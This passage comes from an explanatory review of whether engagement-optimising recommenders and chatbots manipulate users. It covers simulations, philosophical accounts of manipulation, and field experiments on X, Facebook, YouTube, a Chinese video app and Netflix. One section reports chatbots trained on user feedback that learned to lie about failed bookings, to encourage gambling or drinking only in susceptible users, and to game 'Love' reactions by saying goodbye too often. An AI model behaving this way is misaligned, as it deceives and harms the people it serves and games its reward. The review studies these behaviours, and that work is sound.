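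The researchers could then run a new recommender on the network's imitation users before any real user used it. The network predicted tastes from one step to the next almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. It also predicted well how users would change with the random recommender.

The network's estimates were less reliable for the recommenders that most needed checking. Carroll and colleagues trained two long-horizon recommenders entirely on the imitation users, then compared the network's estimates of their combined scores with the true scores.

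| Recommender | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised | 7.17 | 3.36 |
| Penalised | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The network ranked the two recommenders correctly, which may be enough for choosing between them, but it gave the unpenalised one more than twice its true score. It also estimated that the items users picked were worth 1.48 by their natural tastes, when the true figure was −1.83. A company that looked at this recommender alone could have concluded that users were getting something of value. The network was trained on data from users of quite different recommenders, so that data probably included few people whom a system had pushed this far.

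The method also needs a rule for how people choose, because nobody can observe their tastes directly. A somewhat wrong rule did only limited damage in the tests. With real users, though, the researchers could check predicted clicks but not the tastes behind them.

### Chatbots that target susceptible users

Language models can write their own content for each user, so they have more ways to influence people than a feed does. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users. A second language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down, trained the chatbot on both groups, and repeated the process.

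The chatbots had ordinary safety training at the start, but within a few rounds they learned harmful ways to please users. In one setting, a chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of wanting it. In another, users discussed problems such as drinking or gambling, and some rated the chatbot highly for encouraging the habit.

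Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in this second setting respond well to such encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in the susceptible 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one variation, the researchers removed the notes and gave both groups identical opening messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the other users.

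A test that averages over all users can miss this kind of harm. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible. Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the ticket chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from making them.

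Most of these results concern premise 2 more than premise 5. The chatbot exploited weaknesses users already had in judging its answers, without needing to change what they wanted. Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Harm didn't increase significantly when the researchers allowed up to ten, and they attribute this to unstable training.

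One setting comes closer to Russell's claim. Users asked the chatbot whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to raise its later reward by playing down the dangers so that more users would go ahead. The researchers concede that this setting is unrealistic.

At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to messages. In an A/B test on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained hardest for hearts received 28% more of them. It was also more cheerful and scored worse on helpfulness. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot had learned to say goodbye too often. The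 share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. In some conversations it said goodbye in reply after reply, most often when the user's messages were unclear.

This is clear evidence that training on real users' reactions can produce behaviour that earns the reward without serving its purpose, but not that the users changed. The trick was crude enough that the company's staff could notice it by reading the replies. A gradual shift in someone's interests would be much harder to notice.

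### What simulated users can establish

Kasirzadeh and Evans showed with a working example that a learning algorithm can sacrifice clicks now to change a user and gain more later, which had been open to reasonable doubt. Researchers can also use simulations to find out which conditions matter, such as how strongly each post affects people or whether changed users click more, and to test remedies repeatedly on the same simulated users without putting anyone at risk.

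These simulations can't show how often real feeds meet those conditions. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their setup so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and that not every real setting will work this way. Like the earlier models, the simulations assume how users change, so they can't count as evidence for premise 3 or 4. The programmer also chooses the numbers, so a claim that recommenders could shift tastes by a particular amount would only restate those choices.

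Newer simulations replace the fixed formula with a language model. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), each user has a described opinion and level of stubbornness, and the model determines how a post changes that opinion. Users can then respond in ways that no one wrote down in advance, but the simulated changes of opinion need checking against real people, just as a formula's do. *CogManip* (2026), which tests manipulation by chatbots in 1,000 conversations with simulated users, similarly warns that such users may lack the shifting emotions, irrationality and resistance of real ones.

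How much a recommender changes its users could depend heavily on whether they resist. The simulated feed users described so far never suspect that the system is changing them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who do. In its example, a platform keeps showing someone who opposes a policy articles in favour of it, and the person's opinion shifts towards the policy. If the person gradually uses the platform less, their opinion drifts back to where it began. This recovery is also built in, because the model gives every user an innate opinion to return to.

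The simulated recommenders also had unusually good conditions for learning. Sparr trained each of the two deliberately manipulative recommenders for a million sessions. Kasirzadeh and Evans used five unchanging types of user, who were influenced only by the feed. A platform has far more data, but its users also talk to friends, watch the news and lose interest for reasons the system never records. To learn the polarising strategy, the platform's recommender would have to detect the small effect of a few posts on clicks that come much later. That effect would have to be large enough to outweigh the clicks lost in the meantime, and only experiments with real people can measure how large it is.

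## What separates manipulation from ordinary influence

Simulated recommenders have learned to change their users to increase engagement, but changing someone isn't wrong in itself. Teachers, friends and music critics do it too, and any feed draws attention to some things and away from others. Anyone who accuses a recommender of manipulation has to explain how its influence differs from a good critic's.

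Philosophers haven't agreed on what separates manipulation from ordinary influence, even between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts under three headings: trickery, pressure that falls short of coercion, and influence that bypasses reason. It also covers the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's view that no strict definition will work, and that an influence is manipulative to the degree that it resembles clear cases of manipulation.

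The fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't by itself justify deliberate influence, though some people defend it that way. The entry gives the example of a man on a packed subway train. He can't help bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't excuse him if he deliberately shoves a rival for a job out of the door. Similarly, a platform can't justify a particular influence just by pointing out that every feed influences its users.

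### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes four criteria from definitions of human manipulation and examines what each could mean for software. It doesn't combine them into a single definition, because each is hard to measure or gives odd results in some cases.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people, in the sense used in the causal diagrams, if doing so would raise its reward. This depends on the whole training setup and on how easily the system can affect people. A system may have an incentive and never act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, as when a language model imitates manipulative characters in the novels it was trained on.

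*Intent* is the hardest criterion to apply to a machine. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to a system if people can understand the system's behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about some objective. They describe Hal Ashton's proposal that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A recommender always has other items to show, and it benefits from clicks. But it observes only the clicks, not the changed tastes behind them, and engineers often can't tell what it foresees.

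Another test for intent is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. The simulated recommender that polarised its users would pass this test, because it would have stopped polarising them if each post had affected them much less. A system that does something manipulative once, while trying actions at random, would fail it.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion by *covertness*, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. In persuasion, people know about the influence and accept it. True statements can still manipulate, as when someone keeps a friend from flying by mentioning only real crashes. It's also unclear what users would need to know for influence not to count as covert. They may know that software ranks their feed but not what it is trained to maximise. Asking them whether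 a system changed them may itself prompt them to say yes.

On one definition the paper discusses, an action harms a person if they would have been better off overall without it. Some researchers leave harm out of their definition of manipulation and include all intentional influence. By that definition, a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn would be manipulative, although it would be useless if it didn't try to change the students. But some influence seems manipulative even when it does good. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't get round to opting out.

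### Four hard cases

Suppose a music service introduces someone to jazz, and they come to love it and listen for longer. The service had an incentive because it gained listening time. A long-horizon recommender may also have had intent, if it chose the first album to increase later listening. The influence was somewhat covert, since the listener saw a suggested album but not a plan to give them a new taste. The case lacks only harm, so if the criteria did not include harm, or something similar such as the listener's objection, one of the best things a recommender can do would count as manipulation.

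Suppose a user is already angry about immigration and is caught in the loop that Epstein and colleagues proposed, in which angry replies bring more of the same posts. If the posts leave the user no angrier than before, the system is only matching posts to the user poorly, and a better measure of what the user wants would fix it. The system may be manipulating the user if it gains by making them angrier, even briefly. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that feeds have learned to recognise posts that provoke anger and rank them higher, although they expect other causes to explain at least part of the spread of such posts.

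A feed can also get someone into the habit of checking their phone every few minutes without changing their opinions. Addiction is a condition of the person, and manipulation is one possible cause. The habit could be a side effect of showing whatever is most tempting, or a recommender that optimises for long-term engagement could build it up because it leads to more visits.

Covertness is a poor guide to this case, because the user may know that the app is built to bring them back. Carroll and colleagues classify influence as coercion when people know about it but don't accept it. But they also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and this user can still close the app. Nagging and peer pressure, examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are a better comparison, because most people would call them manipulative even though they happen openly. Ashton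 and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, also hold that manipulation can work on people who know about it and understand it.

The simulated recommender that polarised its users comes closest to meeting all four criteria. It had an incentive, it gave up clicks early to gain more later, and real users in the same position would probably not have noticed. Harm is harder to establish, because someone with firmer views and a feed full of agreeable posts may be content, and the definition above covers only harm to that person.

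Pham, Rubel and Castro argue in *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy* that a group can be manipulated even if no individual in it changes very much. One of their examples is the 2010 election in Trinidad and Tobago, where the consultancy Cambridge Analytica encouraged young people in general not to vote. It expected turnout to fall mainly among Afro-Caribbean voters, who tended to support its client's opponents. A feed that pushed millions of people slightly further apart could likewise seriously harm society while hardly affecting any one of them.

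### Compared with what?

To say that a recommender harmed someone by changing them, a critic needs some idea of how the person should have turned out. Ashton and Franklin mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on a whole branch of cooking. Suppose a recipe app gradually gives this person a taste for mushrooms. The verdict depends on the baseline:

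- Judged by the person's initial tastes, the whole change counts against the app.
- Random recipes might also have made the person like mushrooms a little more, so only the change beyond that counts against it.
- Judged by what the person wanted to become, the app has done well.

Each baseline has problems. Treating any departure from initial tastes as harmful would count a news feed as harmful for keeping its readers informed. Random recommendations are only one way to represent life without the recommender. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all would each give a different baseline. People might also become more polarised without the recommender, and it isn't obvious why that outcome should be the standard. The training penalty for departing from natural preference shifts has the same weakness.

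Ashton and Franklin favour the third baseline. They argue that cause and effect alone can't distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one, so a recommender has to learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. For example, people can dislike the fact that they enjoy a guilty pleasure, or that they don't enjoy exercise. They don't necessarily want to change, since someone can feel guilty about watching a trashy programme and still intend to keep watching it.

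People also care how their tastes change. Someone might be glad to discover opera by exploring, but resent a company that had deliberately brought about the same change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders ask permission before showing something likely to change a user, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. This would work only if the system could predict the change.

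Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could also alter the wishes it is supposed to respect. They propose that a system tell users what it has inferred about them, for example that they like 1970s musicals, so that they can correct mistakes. But *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (2022), a talk by the same two researchers, cites an experiment in which people's recorded answers were secretly changed by the experimenters, and the participants often changed their views to match. Telling users that they like musicals might therefore help to create that preference.

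Whether influence counts as manipulation can also depend on when people are asked to judge it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, discuss a test proposed by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, under which a nudge is acceptable if people afterwards judge themselves better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that successful manipulation could pass this test, because it changes the person doing the judging. His stricter test requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that their test gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy whichever option they chose.

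### Which version of the user should the system serve?

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a system that can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values the system doing nothing at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing more at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100. The totals in the table are based on the values Bob holds at each step.

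| Steps | Do nothing | Always show the theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

From the third step on, a system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment does better by converting him. The original Bob would value those three steps of conspiracy theories at −300, and the converted Bob at +300.

The paper proves a more general result for users who can change once and can't change back. If the changed user brings a higher average reward per step than the unchanged user ever could, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the user. However, a longer horizon can also remove an incentive. Clickbait brings immediate reward but erodes trust, so a system that optimises over a longer horizon may avoid it.

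Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. It seems natural to side with the original Bob, but many people would side with the later Diana. Because the two cases have the same numbers, no rule based only on those numbers can protect Bob and also help Diana.

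The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, as the person feels it then | It can pay to make people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction as judged by the person at the end | Any influence can pay if the person ends up approving |
| Satisfaction as judged by the person at the start | It can lock in old tastes or lead people to something they come to hate |
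| Satisfaction as judged by the person they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still reward bad influence |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how the person would have changed anyway | Often the only option is to do nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | It can still reward clickbait |
| Satisfaction as judged by one chosen version of the person | Someone has to choose the version |
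| The best result that every version of the person finds at least as good as having no system | Often the only option is to do nothing |

Their main result is that every objective either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. Even optimising for the person's initial wishes can go wrong. In one example, a man longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

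A long-horizon recommender trained on engagement comes closest to the first objective, because each click reflects the user's tastes at the time. The eighth objective would protect Bob, but it would also forbid the trainer from nudging Diana. The examples are tiny, and they show that each objective can fail but not how often. The objectives fail even though the examples assume that the designer knows exactly what each version of the person wants, so better data about users wouldn't solve the problem.

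### Who is responsible

Ashton and Franklin say in their talk that recommender algorithms are doing what they were designed to do, which is to make money for their owners by increasing the time people spend online. On that account, calling a recommender manipulative may seem to shift the blame to the algorithm, but it need not excuse the company that chose the reward the software maximises.

Carroll and colleagues reply that they are "emphatically *not* absolving designers", who remain responsible for safety even when a system behaves unpredictably. They want a concept of manipulation that doesn't depend on the designer's intent because a system may learn methods that nobody planned. An investigator who looked only for a plan to manipulate users would miss these. The incentives that the incentive criterion examines also come from the company, which decides what to reward and how far ahead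 the system optimises.

The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, as long as they pursue an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar account by Michael Klenk, in which a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method gives them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A company that trains its feed to maximise watch time, and never checks how the feed achieves this, could fit either description even if the software has no intentions. The charge of manipulation is harder to bring against a company that looked carefully for such effects and missed them.

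## Field experiments on whether feeds change users

Evidence for premise 3, that feeds change their users, has to come from real people. The most direct test is to randomly assign people either an engagement-ranked feed or a chronological one and compare the two groups some weeks later.

### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report such a test in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They ran it in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. At the time, X users could choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. The polling firm YouGov recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, paid them a few dollars to stay on it, and surveyed them again about seven weeks later. Both surveys were completed by 4,965 people.

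Before the study, 76% of participants (3,759 people) had been using the ranked feed and 24% (1,206 people) the chronological one. The researchers measured the effect of switching the algorithm on by comparing chronological-feed users who moved to the ranked feed with those who stayed. They measured the effect of switching it off by comparing ranked-feed users who moved to the chronological feed with those who stayed.

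| Outcome | Kept chronological feed | Moved to ranked feed | Effect of switching on (points) | Effect of switching off (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 | −0.8 |
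| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist | 12.0% | 14.4% | +2.3 | −0.7 |

The issues in the second row include inflation, immigration and crime. All the effects of switching on are statistically significant except the last, which narrowly misses significance. None of the effects of switching off is significant. The second experiment had three times as many people as the first, so it is unlikely to have missed an effect of the same size.

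When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people's answers 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Republicans and independents seem to account for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

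Switching the algorithm on had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). In the audit by Milli and colleagues, people felt slightly worse about their political opponents straight after reading ranked tweets. If X's ranked feed was still having that effect in the summer of 2023, it didn't build up into lasting dislike over seven weeks.

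The experiment therefore supports premise 3 only in part. The feed changed people's opinions on matters in the news and which accounts they followed, but not their party loyalties. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks.

### What the ranked feed showed

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both of their feeds. The researchers used a language model to label the posts and the accounts that posted them. A post can count in more than one row of this table.

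| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. The largest political change was that posts from news organisations fell by more than half. The increase in conservative posts was small by comparison.

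The experiment can't show why X's ranking favoured conservative posts. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, gives one explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks the ranking amplified whatever was already drawing attention, which was conservative content in that place and year, and that the change in attitudes may have been a by-product. If so, the same system could push users to the left elsewhere. Gauthier and colleagues also mention the preferences of a platform's owner as a possible influence. Neither explanation requires the change in people's opinions to have benefited the system.

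Engagement rose by 0.14 SD among people who moved to the ranked feed. The ranked feed picks more engaging posts, so people would have used X more even if their opinions had stayed the same. The increase therefore doesn't establish premise 4, that changed users engage more.

### Why switching off might not undo switching on

Switching the algorithm on made users more conservative, but switching it off did not make them less so. Gauthier and colleagues explain this asymmetry through the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduces users to conservative activists, and some users follow them. Those users still see the activists' posts in the chronological feed after they switch the algorithm off.

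To test this, the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the study, whichever feed they were using. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed had 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Participants who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no such difference, because they kept following the same accounts.

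This explanation fits the data, but nobody randomly assigned people to follow activists, so the evidence that following them changed opinions is suggestive. The study also had no group that moved to the ranked feed and then back. Nature Asia's press release *Social sciences* (2026) states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, but the researchers inferred this from long-standing users of the ranked feed, whose opinions before they first used it are unknown.

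Differences between the two groups may also help explain the asymmetry. People had to choose the chronological feed deliberately, and those who had done so were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for these differences. But a trait the survey didn't cover, such as a wish for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one.

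### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The best-known evidence against political effects comes from a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. But the researchers found no significant change in issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

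In related experiments from the collaboration, political attitudes also stayed the same when researchers showed users fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the X study's, because Guess and colleagues tested only switching the algorithm off, and that had no effect on X either. Neither team found an effect on affective polarisation. The X study found its effects in a comparison that the Meta study didn't make, and partly on questions where opinions are easier to shift, such as those about a current investigation.

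Both results can therefore be true, but the X study doesn't prove that Facebook's ranking had changed people before 2020. Switching the ranking off would have shown no effect whether it had changed people lastingly or never changed them at all. The platforms also differ, and during an election campaign people see many political messages whatever their feed contains. An experiment that switched ranking on for people new to Facebook would help to show whether it changes them.

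Experiments in which people leave a platform give some indirect support to the explanation based on followed accounts, because leaving cuts people off from those accounts. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, found a fall in support for Trump that didn't meet the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance. Leaving also removes friends' news, groups and advertisements, so these experiments can't isolate the effect of ranking. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that affective polarisation changed after researchers altered how much hostile content people saw.

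The experiments on X and Meta's platforms couldn't measure how ranking affects what people post, a limitation Milli and colleagues point out in the Meta study. If creators write angrier posts because anger ranks well, those posts reach people in both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal this effect.

### Users' own choices on YouTube

Researchers can also look for a recommender's influence by comparing what people watch with what they would have watched by only following its suggestions. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) did this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using automated accounts that copied real people's viewing.

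They took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same record for all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had chosen. The other three let YouTube decide, by taking the top suggestion beside the current video, a random suggestion from the same list, or a random video from the homepage. The researchers measured the part played by the user's own choices as:

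user's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the bot watched

Under all three rules, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos on average than the people did. The gap was small for viewers of centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right material. People who had just watched several far-right videos close together tended to go on to watch more, but the bots with the same history did not.

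In another test, bots with a far-right history switched to videos from a moderate viewer's watch history. Far-right suggestions almost vanished from the list beside the video after about 30 videos. A few remained on the homepage even after 90, and they faded more slowly there if the bot's far-right history was longer.

This is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations weren't pulling the average viewer towards extremes at the time. It is weaker evidence about premise 3, because a bot has no opinions to change. The method also counts any taste a person brings to the second half of the history as their own preference, even if earlier recommendations gave it to them. Switching off a feed has the same weakness, because the system may already have influenced people before the experiment starts.

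The researchers ran the bots in early 2023, compressed months of viewing into a few days, and used histories only from desktop computers. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019, and it said this cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Nobody can now rerun the experiment on the older system, which had prompted most of the accusations.

### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

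*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that a campaign to get people to go to bed had the opposite effect on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In the spring of 2022, 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user after one reminder appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical day's feed.

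Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost with 100,000 who weren't. During the campaign week, the eligible users spent 14.75% more time on the app at night and 2.18% more overall. Their total use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for another six weeks, and their night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

They propose that the reminders retrained the recommender:

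1. The system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely showed them any and had little chance to correct its mistake.
2. The boost put a celebrity video in front of these users, and their response gave the system new information.
3. The system then changed what it recommended, and the improved feed kept people watching after the boost had ended.

The content of the feeds fits this account. After the campaign, the share of gaming videos in the boosted group's recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the other group's. The shares of anime and sport also rose, while those of farming and cars fell. The categories that gained most tended to be ones that celebrity fans already watched. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted ranking didn't cover, stayed the same. But the researchers inferred the retraining from these patterns rather than observing it. The effect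 is also very large for a single video, since only 18% of the boosted group saw a reminder.

If the explanation is right, people's behaviour changed for weeks because the system had detected an interest they already had, and their tastes may not have changed.

Habit might also have played a part. Luo and colleagues argue against this, saying that habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of videos changed. That is a reasonable argument about what people watched, but not about when they watched, because someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so whatever is on the screen.

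In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song study habit and self-control problems in phone use. A habit is a change in the user and would support premise 3, whereas a lapse of self-control needs no change, since the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model stays the same throughout. Luo and colleagues didn't measure whether users were glad of the extra viewing, so their experiment can't show whether the feed served people better or made it harder for them to stop.

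### Better matching on Netflix

A recommender can raise engagement by finding things people like, and an experiment at Netflix is evidence that this happens. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups among 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender from the start of the experiment, while the other received each improvement as Netflix's engineers released it. All the researchers worked for Netflix.

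Viewing hours rose by 0.37% in the group with the improvements, and the number of different titles people played rose by 1.2%. These subscribers also watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings.

However, the average title was no better matched to subscribers. The share of plays that reached half an hour fell very slightly, as did the share that earned a positive rating. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped and were less likely to enjoy. Subscribers found more titles they liked, but also started more that they didn't finish.

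The experiment is also relevant to the worry that feedback loops narrow what people consume. The improved system recommended the most popular 5% of titles less often and moderately popular ones more often, and viewing became less concentrated across the service. This doesn't show whether each person's tastes became broader or narrower. Because Netflix earns money from subscriptions, its incentives may differ from those of a feed that sells advertising by the minute.

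### Slow persuasion by a chatbot

A feed that influences people does so gradually and without their being told. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured the effect of a chatbot that deliberately influenced people in this way. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

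| Type of persuasion | Change in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 SD | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 points |

The covert chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation, and less than a third of the 0.12 SD effect that Gauthier and colleagues found for X's ranked feed. The comparison with X is rough because the two teams asked about different subjects. People may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, whereas about half the posts in the X feeds were political. A feed can also change whom people follow, and so keep showing them the same kind of message.

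Still, the result counts against the idea that slow, hidden influence is powerful simply because people don't notice it. In the simulated feed that polarised its users, the strategy was worth using only if each opposing post raised later clicking by more than about 2.6%. None of the field experiments measured the effect of a single post on later clicks, but a one-point change after eight weeks of deliberate effort gives no reason to expect a large effect.

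### Opinions, viewing and predictability

Between them, the researchers measured opinions, party loyalty, feelings about opponents, accounts followed, time spent, and what people watched and rated. None measured whether users became easier to predict, the change that Russell says benefits the system.

A change of opinion doesn't show whether a feed has made people easier to predict. Among people who stayed on X's chronological feed, 67% had no negative view of Zelensky, compared with 59% of those who moved to the ranked feed. The ranked feed changed opinions on this question but made them harder to guess from the group average, although a system with each person's history might have found them easier to guess.

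Two findings bear more directly on whether users become more predictable. After the bedtime campaign, users watched a larger share of the videos the system recommended in almost every category. On Netflix, the share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%. But either increase could have occurred because the system got better at predicting what users would watch, even if the users had not changed. To separate these explanations, a platform would have to stop updating a forecasting model and test whether it predicts people more accurately after they have spent time on the ranked feed than after the same time on a chronological one.

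## Whether deployed recommenders have learned to make users predictable

Premise 6 of Russell's argument is that real products have raised engagement by changing their users. A recommender is most likely to learn to do this if its reward covers users' behaviour over a long period. X's published formula scores only the next response, but several large platforms have trained recommenders to optimise for later behaviour too, and their engineers have published partial accounts of how.

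### Recommenders trained to look ahead

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube recommender trained with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a recommendation more likely if a lot of reward followed it in the past. The recommender was one of many programs that proposed videos for a separate network to rank. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes a second YouTube system, SlateQ, which changed the ranking itself. It replaced the ranking network's estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of engagement over an undisclosed number of days.

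*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send people notifications. The older system mainly predicted whether someone would click on a notification or go on to interact with others. The new one was rewarded for activity on Facebook and penalised for each notification it sent.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, had more than 300 million daily users, according to *KuaiRand* (2022), which describes a public dataset from the app. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) rewarded Kuaishou's recommender for getting people to reopen the app sooner. The system chooses videos indirectly, by setting eight weights each time someone asks for more. These weights determine how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and so on count in that person's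 ranking.

Pinterest, where people collect images, has added longer-term predictions to an ordinary ranking formula. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) trained the ranker to predict what a user will save or download later in the session after opening an image.

| System | Reward | How far ahead | Reported gain | Compared with |
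|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, REINFORCE | User activity after a click | 4 to 10 hours | Watch time +0.85% | Same reward, older learning rule |
| YouTube, SlateQ | Engagement | Undisclosed number of days | Positive, shown only in a graph | Myopic version of the same network |
| Facebook notifications | Activity, minus a penalty per notification | Undisclosed | "Significant", no figure | Predictions of immediate responses |
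| Kuaishou | Faster return, plus watch time and interactions | Each session counts 5% less than the one before | App opens +0.45%, daily users +0.2% | Automated search for good weights |
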